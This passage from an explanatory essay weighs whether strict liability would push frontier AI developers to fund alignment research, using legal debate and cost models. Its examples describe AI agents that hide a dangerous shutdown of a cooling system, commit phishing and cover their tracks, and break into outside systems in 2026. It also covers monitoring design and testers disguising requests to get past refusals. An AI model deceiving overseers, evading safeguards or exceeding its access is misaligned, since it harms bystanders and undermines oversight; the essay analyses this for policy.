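# Whether strict liability would lead frontier AI developers to fund alignment research

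## What the claim says and which liability rules it compares

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever harmed them and recover money, and by default it applies to artificial intelligence. In most tort cases, the defendant pays only if he was careless. For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, courts apply strict liability, which means the defendant pays for the harm he caused even if he took reasonable care. Legal scholars disagree about whether strict liability should extend to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One argument for extending it, which has little to do with compensating victims, is that a developer that must pay for all the harm its systems cause will spend money on learning how to make them safe.

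Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the argument in a series of articles. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that stays safe however capable it becomes. Weil grants that regulators can effectively order companies to adopt existing safety practices, but he argues that they are bad at making companies look for new ones. Expecting to have to pay for harm they cause, he argues, would give companies a reason to look. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) adds that companies under prescriptive rules have "little reason to exceed them". It also says that a liable developer might change the high-level architecture of its systems, invest more in alignment and interpretability research, and test new models harder before releasing them.

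Research is only one item on that list. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of his longer law review article, Weil predicted that full liability would lead companies to invest more in alignment and to move more slowly. In an interview that same year, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said he would want a developer with doubts about a system to wait six months for better interpretability tools. A company could do this by waiting for someone else's tools, without funding any research. The claim about research therefore needs its own support, because it does not follow from the more familiar claim that liability makes people careful.

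### What the research produces

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of its output consists of training methods. For example, some developers write a document, which they call a constitution or a spec, that sets out principles for how a model should behave, and use it to help generate the model's training data. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites such documents as one way developers now exercise substantial, though imperfect, control over a model's answers.

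Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. An AI model is a vast array of numbers adjusted by training, so there is no programmer-written code that they could read instead. One product of this research is a probe, a small program that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the model's internal signals, such as one that tends to accompany deception. A probe can raise an alarm even when the model's visible output looks harmless.

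Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, and it typically produces a battery of tests. OpenAI runs one for biological risk. Ramakrishnan recounts that the company reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. Developers can use such tests to decide when to add safeguards or hold a model back, but the tests alone don't make a model safer. People often use "alignment research" loosely for all three kinds of work, and Weil's claim is most plausible in that wide sense.

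### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

Suppose a factory owner tells an AI agent to cut the energy bill. The agent switches off a cooling system and hides this from the owner, and the resulting fire destroys the house next door. The neighbour sues the model's developer, and what she has to prove depends on the liability rule.

Under negligence she must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the fire. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts judge reasonable care by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom. Weil thinks that in practice the inquiry is narrow. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly,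 Weil expects in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that a developer which has done all the standard training, testing and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weak points) will usually escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably not hold. If he is right, a developer that already follows industry custom would not reduce the damages it owes by spending another million dollars on finding something better.

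Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the developer was. The neighbour would have to show that the AI system caused the fire, and that the fire came from the kind of danger that led the court to apply strict liability. American courts apply strict liability mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals. The two main requirements are that the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful, and that it is uncommon. Weil believes courts could treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues call that conceivable, since only a handful of firms do such work and the risks may prove unusually large. They also warn that courts are reluctant to add activities to the list, and that they typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for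 a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands. A model that thousands of customers already use looks much like such an object.

Lawyers often describe products liability, the law of defective products, as strict, and for manufacturing defects it is. If one bottle in a million leaves the plant with a crack, the maker pays, however good its inspections were. But every copy of an AI model contains the same numbers, so a dangerous tendency belongs to the model's design. For design defects, many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible, which comes close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. The neighbour would again need an expert to name a technique that the developer should have used, and the expert can't do that if nobody has invented one. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as a consumer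 would expect. Ramakrishnan regards this as arguably the only truly strict form of design-defect liability, and adds that plaintiffs who win under it could very often have won by inference from circumstantial evidence, much as in a negligence case. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe products liability as a mixture whose strictness varies from state to state.

Whichever rule applies, a court that finds for the neighbour will award compensatory damages to cover the loss, which here is the value of the house and its contents. American courts add punitive damages only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil wants to relax that condition so that developers also pay for catastrophes that nearly happened.

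Strict liability is not the general rule for AI developers in the United States today. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them, and no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Advocates of a stricter rule are still drafting bills. One of these, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would limit strict liability to disasters above a set size. Weil is therefore predicting how companies would respond to a rule they do not yet face.

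### Centrepiece or supplement

The fullest exchange on the subject took place in 2024 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Van der Merwe and colleagues opened it in May by arguing that tort law should play a useful but secondary role, and that if forced to choose, we should probably choose regulation over tort law. They gave several reasons. A victim must trace her injury to a particular model, and someone whose bank password a criminal stole with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. Some harms, such as interference in elections, leave nobody with an ordinary injury to sue over. Lawsuits can take years. The threat of damages also deters only a company that sees the danger, and the developers who most underrate their own models' risks may be the most eager to release them.

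But on the narrower question of research, the three authors accepted much of what Weil has to show. They agreed that tort law can encourage developers to invest in safety beyond what regulation requires, and that strict liability gives an especially clear incentive to do so, because a company could comply with every regulation and still have to pay damages.

Weil replied in August that tort law should be central, with regulation and other tools filling the gaps. To the complaint about slowness, he said that a legislature can announce the liability rule in advance, and that companies change their behaviour because they expect to pay, well before any court awards damages. To counter developers' overconfidence, he proposed compulsory insurance, which would bring a more cautious party into the decision. He also argued that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, since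 nobody has to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts are unsure. His main argument was that no regulator can write rules that would make frontier AI safe, except by banning models above some level of capability. He would therefore leave the search for safety to the companies that have the expertise and make them pay when they fall short.

Weil overstated his opponents' agreement when he wrote that they acknowledge that only strict liability gives companies a reason to seek new ways of reducing risk. They had said that negligence can also lead a company to do more than regulation demands, for example by following its industry's safety standards because a court would hold any departure against it. That example helps Weil more than it hurts him, since such a company is catching up with practices that others already follow.

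Weil's contrast with regulation also has a weakness, because it works best against a rulebook that lists required practices. A regulator who had to approve each model before release would also give developers a reason to do research, at least until the approval came through. Weil separately argues that regulators cannot tell acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts disagree so deeply, and that a company has little further incentive to improve once it has approval. The first argument is stronger than the second, because a developer that expects to seek approval for a new model every few months will soon have a reason to improve again.

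Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the May article, has since criticised Weil's account of negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a dangerous model can be careless in itself, however diligently the developer tested it. A drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take, and he sees no reason a court could not apply the same reasoning to an AI model. Drivers are not asked to justify driving at all because society tolerates ordinary driving, but it has no similar tolerance for releasing a system that might do serious harm in ways its maker can neither predict nor prevent. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's misbehaviour was unforeseeable or unpreventable. The companies say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

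If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence liability already gives developers some reason to pay for research, because a company that cannot make a model safe must either withhold it or risk a jury finding it negligent. Strict liability would then have a smaller advantage than Weil supposes, but it would still give developers a reason to fund research beyond what would satisfy a jury. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how large that advantage is, since Ramakrishnan's precedents come from other fields and courts have only begun to hear cases about general-purpose models.

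The choice of liability rule can also affect whether developers evaluate their models. Thorough testing creates a record of what a developer knew, and under negligence a plaintiff can use that record against it, so some companies may prefer not to look for dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention strict liability for certain kinds of risk as one possible solution, since the plaintiff would no longer need to prove fault. Ramakrishnan considers it a partial solution at most, because evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

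Three objections would stand even if Weil were right about negligence, and he has conceded something to each. Developers who face lawsuits mainly over everyday harms may fund research that prevents those harms but does little about catastrophes. Weil admits this is possible but does not think it likely. Rivals can use the results of safety research without paying for them, so Weil expects most developers to spend too little on it even if they have to pay for the harm they cause. And a company has no financial reason to care how far a disaster might exceed the size that would bankrupt it.

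## How expected damages turn into a research budget

Economists who study accidents have a standard way of predicting how much someone will spend to avoid them, and the claim that strict liability would lead developers to fund alignment research applies it. The reasoning is easiest to follow in an ideal case, where every victim sues and recovers in full, no rival can use the developer's research, and the developer can afford any award. Real companies do not operate under these conditions, but if the argument failed even in the ideal case, there would be little reason to test it in others.

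### The developer's sum

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) starts from the textbook model, in which a person who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care. Each extra dollar makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before. The total expected cost is the spending on care plus the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage it would do. The best level of care minimizes this total.

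A frontier developer can also spend money on finding new ways to be careful, so the formula needs another term. Let x be its spending on ordinary precautions, such as monitoring and the known kinds of testing, and let r be its spending on alignment research. Let L be the size of the harm and p(x, r) the chance that it happens, which falls as either kind of spending rises. A developer that has to pay for the harm however careful it was will try to minimise

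x + r + p(x, r)L

Suppose the developer has settled on a budget and is considering one more dollar of research. That dollar raises r by one and reduces the last term by the fall in probability multiplied by L. If the reduction is worth more than a dollar, the developer should spend it. Because returns diminish, the developer eventually reaches the point where one more dollar of research reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, and it stops there. At that point −(∂p/∂r)L = 1, where ∂p/∂r is the change in probability per extra dollar of research. The same condition holds for x, so at the best mix the last dollar of research and the last dollar of ordinary precaution reduce expected harm by the same amount. Weil makes the general point that strict liability encourages companies to invest in precaution until marginal costs equal marginal benefits.

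Developers can rarely buy research one dollar at a time, so in practice they compare totals. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and a one-time $20 million research programme would cut that chance to 1%. Without the programme, the developer's expected damages are 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. With it, they fall to $50 million, and adding the cost of the research brings the total to $70 million. Since this is $30 million less, the developer funds the programme, even if no official orders the research or knows that it is possible.

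Suppose the same researchers propose a follow-up that would cost another $20 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.8%. This would reduce expected damages by 0.2% of $5 billion, or $10 million, so the developer turns it down. That is also the best choice for society, at least if L covers everything that victims would lose, because spending $20 million to avoid $10 million of expected harm leaves people worse off overall. A strictly liable developer makes this choice because it pays for both the research and the damages, and a well-meaning planner would try to minimise the same total. Liability is supposed to produce the right amount of safety research, which may be less than safety researchers would like.

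The right amount to spend also depends on how widely the developer can use the results. If it runs three separate systems with the same risk, and the technique works on all of them, the first programme saves $150 million for the same $20 million. Even the follow-up now saves $30 million and becomes worth funding. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), the main formal comparison of the two rules, likewise models expected losses as proportional to how much of the risky activity the injurer engages in. Strict liability should therefore give the strongest incentive to fund this research to developers whose systems are used most.

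A liable developer will raise its prices to cover the expected damages, but in a competitive market it still has a reason to reduce them. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who must compensate injured pedestrians raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents. People then take fewer taxis, which Shavell counts as a benefit because the old fare left out part of the cost of the ride. Each driver still wants to keep his own accident costs down, because he would lose passengers if he charged more than a safer driver. Similarly, a developer that could have spent $20 million to save $50 million and didn't would lose customers if it charged more than a safer competitor.

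### A developer that already takes reasonable care

Shavell compares strict liability with negligence under simplifying assumptions. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. The legal system costs nothing to run, and courts can tell without error whether someone took due care. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care then never pays damages. A careful driver therefore has no financial reason to consider the risk that each extra mile poses to pedestrians, and may go for a drive on a whim.

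The cause is the narrow inquiry that Weil illustrated with his SUV driver, in which the court ignores how much he drives. Shavell observes that the same thing will happen with anything else courts leave out of the negligence standard, such as research. If courts do not consider how much a firm researches safety technology, he writes, one would not expect a firm under negligence to invest enough in it. He cites Richard Posner's textbook on law and economics for the point, so the core of the claim about AI developers predates the debate in Lawfare by more than forty years.

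For a developer that already meets the standard of care, the running example comes out like this:

| Liability rule | Expected cost without the programme | Expected cost with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $70 million |
| Negligence, standard already met | $0 | $20 million |

The table leaves out the developer's spending on ordinary precautions, which is the same in every case. Under negligence, the victims bear the expected harm of $100 million. The programme would still halve that harm, but the developer would spend $20 million and get no financial return.

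Shavell also offers a reason why courts leave such things out. To hold a driver to the right number of miles, a court would have to decide how many miles he ought to drive, which takes far more information than deciding whether he was speeding. Judging research would be at least as hard, because a court would have to decide which projects a developer should have funded several years earlier, before anybody knew which would work. Shavell does expect courts to extend the standard wherever they can easily tell what the right level is. A jury could probably recognise a developer that had done no safety research, but it would struggle to fault one that had spent $80 million when it should have spent $100 million.

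The comparison changes if the victims are the company's own customers. Shavell gives the example of restaurants that might cause food poisoning. If customers know how risky each restaurant is, they treat the risk as part of the price of a meal, and a dirty restaurant loses business even without liability. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for having a clean kitchen, so it has no reason to clean. Similarly, a bank choosing between two AI models might pay extra for the safer one if it could tell which one was safer. The neighbour in the factory fire can't influence the factory through what she buys, and Weil rests much of his case for liability on people in her position.

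### Research that makes care cheaper

The table makes negligence look worse than it is because it leaves out that research can also lower the cost of meeting the standard. Suppose courts expect a developer to red-team every new model with human specialists, at a cost of $60 million, and a $20 million project would automate half of that work. The developer would save $30 million on its next model alone, so it will fund the project under either rule, even though the project may not reduce the chance of harm at all.

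*It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) models two polluting firms that choose how much to emit and how much to spend on research that makes cutting emissions cheaper. Under negligence, a firm pays for damage only if it exceeds an emission limit. If the government has full information, it can get both firms to do the socially best amount of research under either negligence or strict liability, as long as it also subsidizes research to make up for the benefits that spill over to the other firm. Negligence does as well as strict liability here because the government knows enough to set the limit at exactly the right level, and a firm that has to meet a demanding limit values cheaper ways of meeting it.

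Frontier AI fits this picture only partly. Some research cuts the cost of known safeguards, and a developer under negligence has good reason to pay for it. But the research that Weil most wants would reduce dangers for which there is no adequate safeguard yet, and no court can set a limit that assumes one. Many projects would do both. For example, an interpretability tool might replace some human testers and also catch deception that they would have missed. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard would count the saved wages but not the benefit of catching more deception, so it would fund only some of the projects that a strictly liable developer would. In *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law*, Jacob studies innovations that change both the cost of care and the level of risk, and he also finds that the two rules provide different incentives.

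Research can also change the negligence standard itself. Endres and Friehe (2011), in *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law*, study a firm that can clean up emissions after producing them, as a chimney scrubber does, or improve its production process so that it emits less. Very roughly, an AI developer has the same choice between a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a training method that makes the model less inclined to give them. Endres and Friehe find that under negligence, a firm that obeys the standard cares mainly about how an invention might affect what the standard will require of it, so it may have no reason to improve the production process. An AI developer that proved a safer training method feasible might likewise worry that courts would expect it to use the method from then on.

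The distortion can affect the kind of research as well as the amount. Endres and Friehe's *Led on the Wrong Track?* finds that polluters choose the socially best innovation under strict liability but can choose the wrong one under negligence. Their *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* (2012) finds that when two firms compete, research incentives under negligence depend on when the policymaker sets the standard of care, whether each firm has its own standard, and whether precautions last. Nobody can settle those details in advance for AI developers, because courts will work out their standard of care case by case. It is therefore hard to predict how much research a negligence rule would produce, but that is no reason to think the amount would be zero.

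Strict liability can also work poorly in these models when the firm has market power. Endres and Friehe model a polluting monopolist, which already produces less than the socially optimal amount to keep its price up. Strict liability reduces its output further, so negligence is often better overall if technology is fixed. If the firm can also do research, the ranking may reverse, because a strictly liable firm considers the same factors as a social planner, although it weights them differently. Market power is a reasonable concern here because there are only a few frontier developers.

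Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) reach a conclusion less favorable to Weil. They modeled a company developing autonomous vehicles and fitted the model to the American car market. The company chooses how much to invest in safety, when to start selling and what to charge. A strict liability rule that made the vehicles safer in the long run reduced safety investment in the short run and slowed adoption, whereas a negligence rule encouraged early investment without making the vehicles less safe later. This result may differ from Shavell's because his injurers make their choices only once. AI developers also decide when to release, and their most important safety research may be what they do before the next release. A model fitted only to the car market is weak evidence about AI developers, but it does show that a liability rule can lead a company to do the right amount of research eventually and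 still reduce it early on.

### Paying to find out how dangerous a system is

Evaluation fits the formula less well than other research, because a test does not by itself make a harm less likely. It helps when the developer acts differently after seeing the result. Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and in a paper with Louis Kaplow the same year. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, who build on both papers, strict liability in each led injurers to obtain the socially best amount of information and then take the right amount of care.

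A variant of the running example shows why. The chance of harm is again 2%, but the developer doesn't know how bad the harm would be. It is equally likely to be $1 billion or $9 billion, an average of $5 billion. A safeguard that would halve the chance costs $60 million. A developer that knows only the average faces expected damages of $100 million, so it expects the safeguard to save $50 million and doesn't buy it. A developer that first ran an evaluation would know which case it was in. It would buy the safeguard in the dangerous case, where the saving is $90 million and the net gain $30 million, but not in the milder case, where the saving is only $10 million. Since the two cases are equally likely, the evaluation is worth $15 million on average, both to society and to a strictly liable developer, which will pay up to that amount for it.

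Under negligence, the value of the same evaluation depends on what the court considers. If the court judges with hindsight whether the system needed the safeguard, a developer that hasn't tested its system will always buy the safeguard, for $60 million, to avoid liability. A developer that has tested buys it only if the system is dangerous, for an average of $30 million. The evaluation therefore saves the developer $30 million, twice its value to society. Kaplow and Shavell found this sort of excess, which arises because a firm that meets the standard escapes all liability. But if the court requires the safeguard only of developers that knew their system was dangerous, a developer that hasn't tested spends nothing and owes nothing. Testing would give it an even chance of having to spend $60 million, so it would prefer not to test. A court could change this by treating the failure to test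 as negligent in itself. Shavell considered rules that took account of the decision to get information and rules that looked only at care, and concluded that the results under negligence depend on the details of the rule.

These results assume that injurers are risk-neutral and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that when insurance is available, information can have a negative value to a risk-averse injurer under either rule. An injurer that seeks information may learn that its activity is the dangerous kind, and insurance lets those who remain ignorant avoid that risk. The argument that strict liability encourages evaluation is therefore strongest for developers that carry their own risk.

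### Leaving the choice to the developer

If firms neglect research under a negligence rule because courts leave it out of the standard, courts could include it. Endres and colleagues model this as "double negligence", under which a firm escapes liability only if it meets both an emission limit and a technology standard. When the government doesn't know each firm's research costs and must treat all firms alike, double negligence does better than strict liability under fairly modest conditions. But the government in their model still knows how much firms gain from polluting, how much damage they do and how much research spills over. A court or agency writing a technology standard for alignment would have to know which techniques work, and at present nobody does.

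Weil's argument from knowledge is strongest here. A regulator has to estimate the risk, the cost of complying and the benefit before any harm occurs, whereas a liability rule requires none of these estimates in advance. Legislators who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can therefore still agree that whoever causes harm should pay for it. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to reduce its liability, and it knows its own systems better than any agency does. The idea goes back at least to *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), which names four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. One is whether private parties know more about the risks than the authorities do. Two others are whether those parties could pay for the harm in full and whether anyone would sue them, and for AI these two may well count against liability.

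However, the developer has to make the estimates that the regulator no longer makes, and it may make them badly. The $50 million saving in the running example assumes the developer believes its system has a 2% chance of causing the harm. A developer that puts the chance at 0.5% would expect the programme to save only $12.5 million, and would turn it down. Because the programme costs $20 million and halves the risk, it is worth funding only if the developer puts the chance at 0.8% or higher. Liability therefore moves disagreement about the risks of AI from the legislature to the company. A developer also learns from paying damages, but when the harm is rare and very large, it learns too late.

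A developer can also know its own system well without knowing which research would make it safer, as Weil's starting premise implies. If the $20 million programme has only a 40% chance of working, its expected saving falls from $50 million to $20 million, and the developer would gain nothing on average by funding it. A programme less likely to succeed would need to offer a larger saving. Weil's argument still holds as a comparison, since a regulator would presumably be even worse at choosing research that works. But it cannot show that developers will want to fund research that is unlikely to succeed, as much alignment research is.

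### Delay and legal doubt

Weil argues that companies act on the liability they expect. This fits the formula, since every term in it is a forecast the developer makes when setting its budget. A legislature could therefore change research spending by passing a statute, even if nobody ever sued under it, though Weil concedes that judges developing the rule case by case may be too slow.

But a company values money it will save later less than money it has now. Suppose the damages in the running example would fall due in four years, and the developer discounts future money at 15% a year because its investors expect that return elsewhere. The $50 million saving is then worth about $29 million today ($50 million ÷ 1.15⁴). That is still more than the research's $20 million cost, so the developer funds it. Now suppose there is also only an even chance that strict liability will apply to the developer,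 and that it would otherwise face a negligence standard it already meets. The expected value of the saving drops to about $14 million, which is less than the research would cost.

Either obstacle alone would leave the programme worth funding. With an even chance of strict liability but no delay, the programme would be worth $25 million. If strict liability were certain, the developer would still fund it with damages six years away. Together, the two obstacles make the programme a bad investment unless the developer thinks the chance of strict liability is at least 70%. An early statute that turned an even chance into a certainty would add about $14 million to the programme's value, bringing it back above its cost.

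The discount rate also matters. At 5% a year, the $50 million would be worth about $41 million today, and even with the legal doubt it would narrowly exceed the cost of the research. A government using the lower rate would want the programme to go ahead, while a company using the higher one would refuse it. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Bertram and Rundshagen, 2007) showed that, for polluting firms, the size of the gap between private and social discount rates affects which liability rule works best. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm, but it doesn't bring the developer's discount rate down to the public's.

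Legislating for narrower cases could reduce the legal doubt. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that covers AI conduct that would be a tort if a person did it. In one of his examples, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and covers its tracks. Under current law, he says, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would have to show that the agent's conduct was wrongful by human standards, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, and could no longer assume that following industry custom would protect it. Any research that made such conduct less likely would reduce the developer's expected damages.

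Doubt about whether strict liability will apply would also weaken the incentive less if a diligent developer faced more liability for negligence than the calculation assumes. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, courts should let the victim's case go to a jury even without further evidence that the developer was careless. A developer with good safety practices would then still run some risk of paying damages. If it expected to lose 40% of the negligence cases brought over the harm in the running example, the programme would be worth about $20 million to it, enough to break even, despite the four-year delay and only an even chance of strict liability. A developer slightly less confident of winning those cases would fund the research.

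## What a liable developer could buy instead of research

A strictly liable developer will fund research if each dollar spent saves more than a dollar in expected damages. But it gains equally from saving that money in other ways. It can block dangerous answers, monitor its systems, sell to fewer customers, delay releases, hire better lawyers or leave a market. Some of these measures prevent harm, while others only reduce how much of the damages the developer pays. Strict liability could therefore change a company's behaviour substantially and still produce little alignment research.

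The entries in this table are rough, because costs vary a lot between systems.

| Option | Cost to the developer | Speed | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | Running costs, blocked legitimate requests | Weeks or months | Known kinds of misuse |
| Monitoring | Extra computing for as long as the system runs | Weeks | Harmful actions that a monitor can recognise |
| Restricted access | Lost sales | Days | Misuse by customers |
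| Delay | Lost revenue | Immediate | All risks from the system, until release |
| Contract terms | Little, unless customers object | Next contract | The developer's share of the bill |
| Legal defence | Fees, mostly after a harm | After a harm | The chance and size of an award |
| Higher prices | Some lost customers | Immediate | Harm, to the extent that people use the system less |
| Withdrawal | All revenue from that market | Immediate | All harm in that market |
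| Alignment research | Salaries and computing power | Months or years, if it works | The model's tendency to cause harm |

Research is slow, and its results are uncertain. Its main advantage is that a training method that removes a dangerous tendency does so in every copy of the model, including copies nobody monitors, and may work on the next model too.

### Containing the model

Filters, monitoring and restricted access are forms of containment, which limits the damage a model can do without changing how it tends to behave. Alignment research tries to change those tendencies. A developer can buy both, but it gains less from alignment research the more it contains the model.

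Suppose that, in the running example, a $10 million filter would halve the chance of the $5 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The developer buys the filter first because it's cheaper than the $20 million research programme. The research would then cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, saving $25 million instead of the $50 million it would have saved without the filter. That is still slightly more than the research costs. But if the filter cut the chance to 0.4%, the same research would save only $10 million, and the developer would turn it down.

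A planner would make the same choice, because victims benefit equally whether a filter or a training method keeps them safe. Skipping the research is a mistake only if the research has value that the calculation leaves out, such as its use on later models, which current filters may not stop. A strictly liable developer has some reason to consider that value, since it will pay for the harm its next model causes, but the benefit is distant and hard to estimate.

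Containment can also be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for its new monitoring at about 20% of that used to run the monitored models, though the share varies widely. Small detectors read the model's internal signals at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

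At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million a year running the models it monitors would pay $20 million a year for monitoring, as much as the whole research programme in the running example. The cost of monitoring also grows with use, whereas the developer pays for the research once. This favours research at large developers, but only if the results make them confident enough to monitor less. OpenAI doesn't seem close to that confidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its Astra model, says that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. It also says the company's goal is models so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards, so OpenAI would still be running the safeguards even if it met that goal.

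Some spending on containment also supports alignment research. Detectors that read a model's internal signals work on the same principle as the probes that interpretability researchers build, so a developer that wants better monitoring has a reason to pay for some interpretability research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is hard to classify as either containment or alignment research. In OpenAI's own tests, testers disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks to get past the model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A developer worried about lawsuits would value this improvement, but it protects against malicious users more than against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own.

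Restricting access is quicker than research. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers first access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and warned other customers that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. The company loses sales and goodwill with these restrictions, but it doesn't have to discover anything new.

### Paying less without preventing harm

Software companies already sell their products "as is" and disclaim all liability in contract terms that users must accept, as the policy writer Dean Ball describes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. American courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products when they adopted strict liability, but software disclaimers have mostly held.

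A disclaimer binds only those who agree to it, so the neighbour in the factory fire can still sue the developer. But the developer could require the factory owner to reimburse it for any such claim. Although the neighbour would still be compensated, the developer would have much less reason to make the agent safer. The owner would then have a reason to use the agent carefully, but no way to do alignment research on it.

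Contracts can also make the developer cover its customers' losses. Ball notes that cloud computing companies routinely do this for low-risk uses. He imagines AI developers offering generous terms to a florist and harsher ones to a hospital, with the price based on a quantitative estimate of the risk. If those estimates were good, a developer with a safer model could offer better terms and win customers. But Ball's scheme would shield participating developers from tort claims, and he doubts that it would deal with catastrophes.

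A liable developer could also spend the money on lawyers. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that liable companies might find "powerful legal teams to be a safer investment than investments in safety", but gives no figures. Trout was criticising Weil's plan for punitive damages, which he thought would send developers a noisy signal about which risks to reduce.

In the running example, the developer could gain more from legal defence than from research. A developer pays for research in advance, but it pays for most of its legal defence only if the harm happens. If fighting the case would cost $100 million, a 2% chance of harm makes the expected cost only $2 million. If the lawyers could be expected to reduce the damages by 40%, expected damages would fall from $100 million to $60 million, for a net gain of $38 million, compared with $30 million from the research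 programme on its own.

The developer can still pay for both lawyers and research. Halving the chance of harm would save half of the $62 million in expected damages and fees that remain after hiring the lawyers. That is $31 million, more than the $20 million the research costs. But if the lawyers could cut damages by 65%, the research would save only $18.5 million and the developer would drop it. Under strict liability the lawyers would have less to argue about, because it would no longer matter how careful the developer had been. They could still dispute what caused the harm, how much the victims lost and whether the rule applies at all.

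Raising prices displaces less research, because a developer with competitors still gains by reducing the expected damages it passes on to customers. The same is true of the taxi drivers in Shavell's example.

### Waiting and withdrawing

Weil suggested on AXRP that a developer might wait six months for better interpretability tools. A developer can wait without funding the tools, by leaving the research to universities, governments or a competitor. If every developer left the research to others, the tools might take much longer than six months.

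Waiting is also an expensive way to avoid a harm of the size in the running example. Suppose the system would earn $10 million a week in profit, and the developer could never recover the profit it lost by waiting. Waiting six months, or 26 weeks, would cost $260 million. If the new tools were free and halved the risk, they would save $50 million in expected damages, enough to justify a wait of five weeks. To justify six months at the same 2% chance, the harm would have to be about $26 billion, and the developer would have to expect to pay all of it. Funding the research is far cheaper than waiting, provided money can make the tools arrive sooner.

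A company can also stop serving the customers most likely to get it sued. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied such a withdrawal in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its product failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. After these lawsuits and others over silicone breast implants, large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting then fell by roughly a third relative to patenting for other medical devices, but they found no significant change in patents for the polymers themselves. So the suppliers, whose liability had risen, don't seem to have responded by doing more research. Leaving was easy for them because implants made up a tiny part of their sales. A frontier developer could similarly refuse to serve hospitals, but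 it could hardly give up AI models altogether.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, found more encouraging results among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. It compared the firms' product liability insurance costs, a measure of expected liability, with their research spending and the number of new products they introduced. Higher liability costs were associated with more research when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, with a stronger effect on research into products than into production processes. The association may arise partly because firms with novel, risky products both do more research and pay more for insurance. The study also counted all product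 research, including work unrelated to safety.

Neither study tested whether liability leads a firm to study a danger that nobody yet knows how to remove. Together they suggest that the size of the expected liability matters, and that a company may do less research if it faces the very large liabilities that advocates of strict liability for AI usually have in mind.

### After the 2026 incidents

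In 2026, several developers found that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, and Meta and Google later disclosed similar cases. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, for which developers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to see what it can do.

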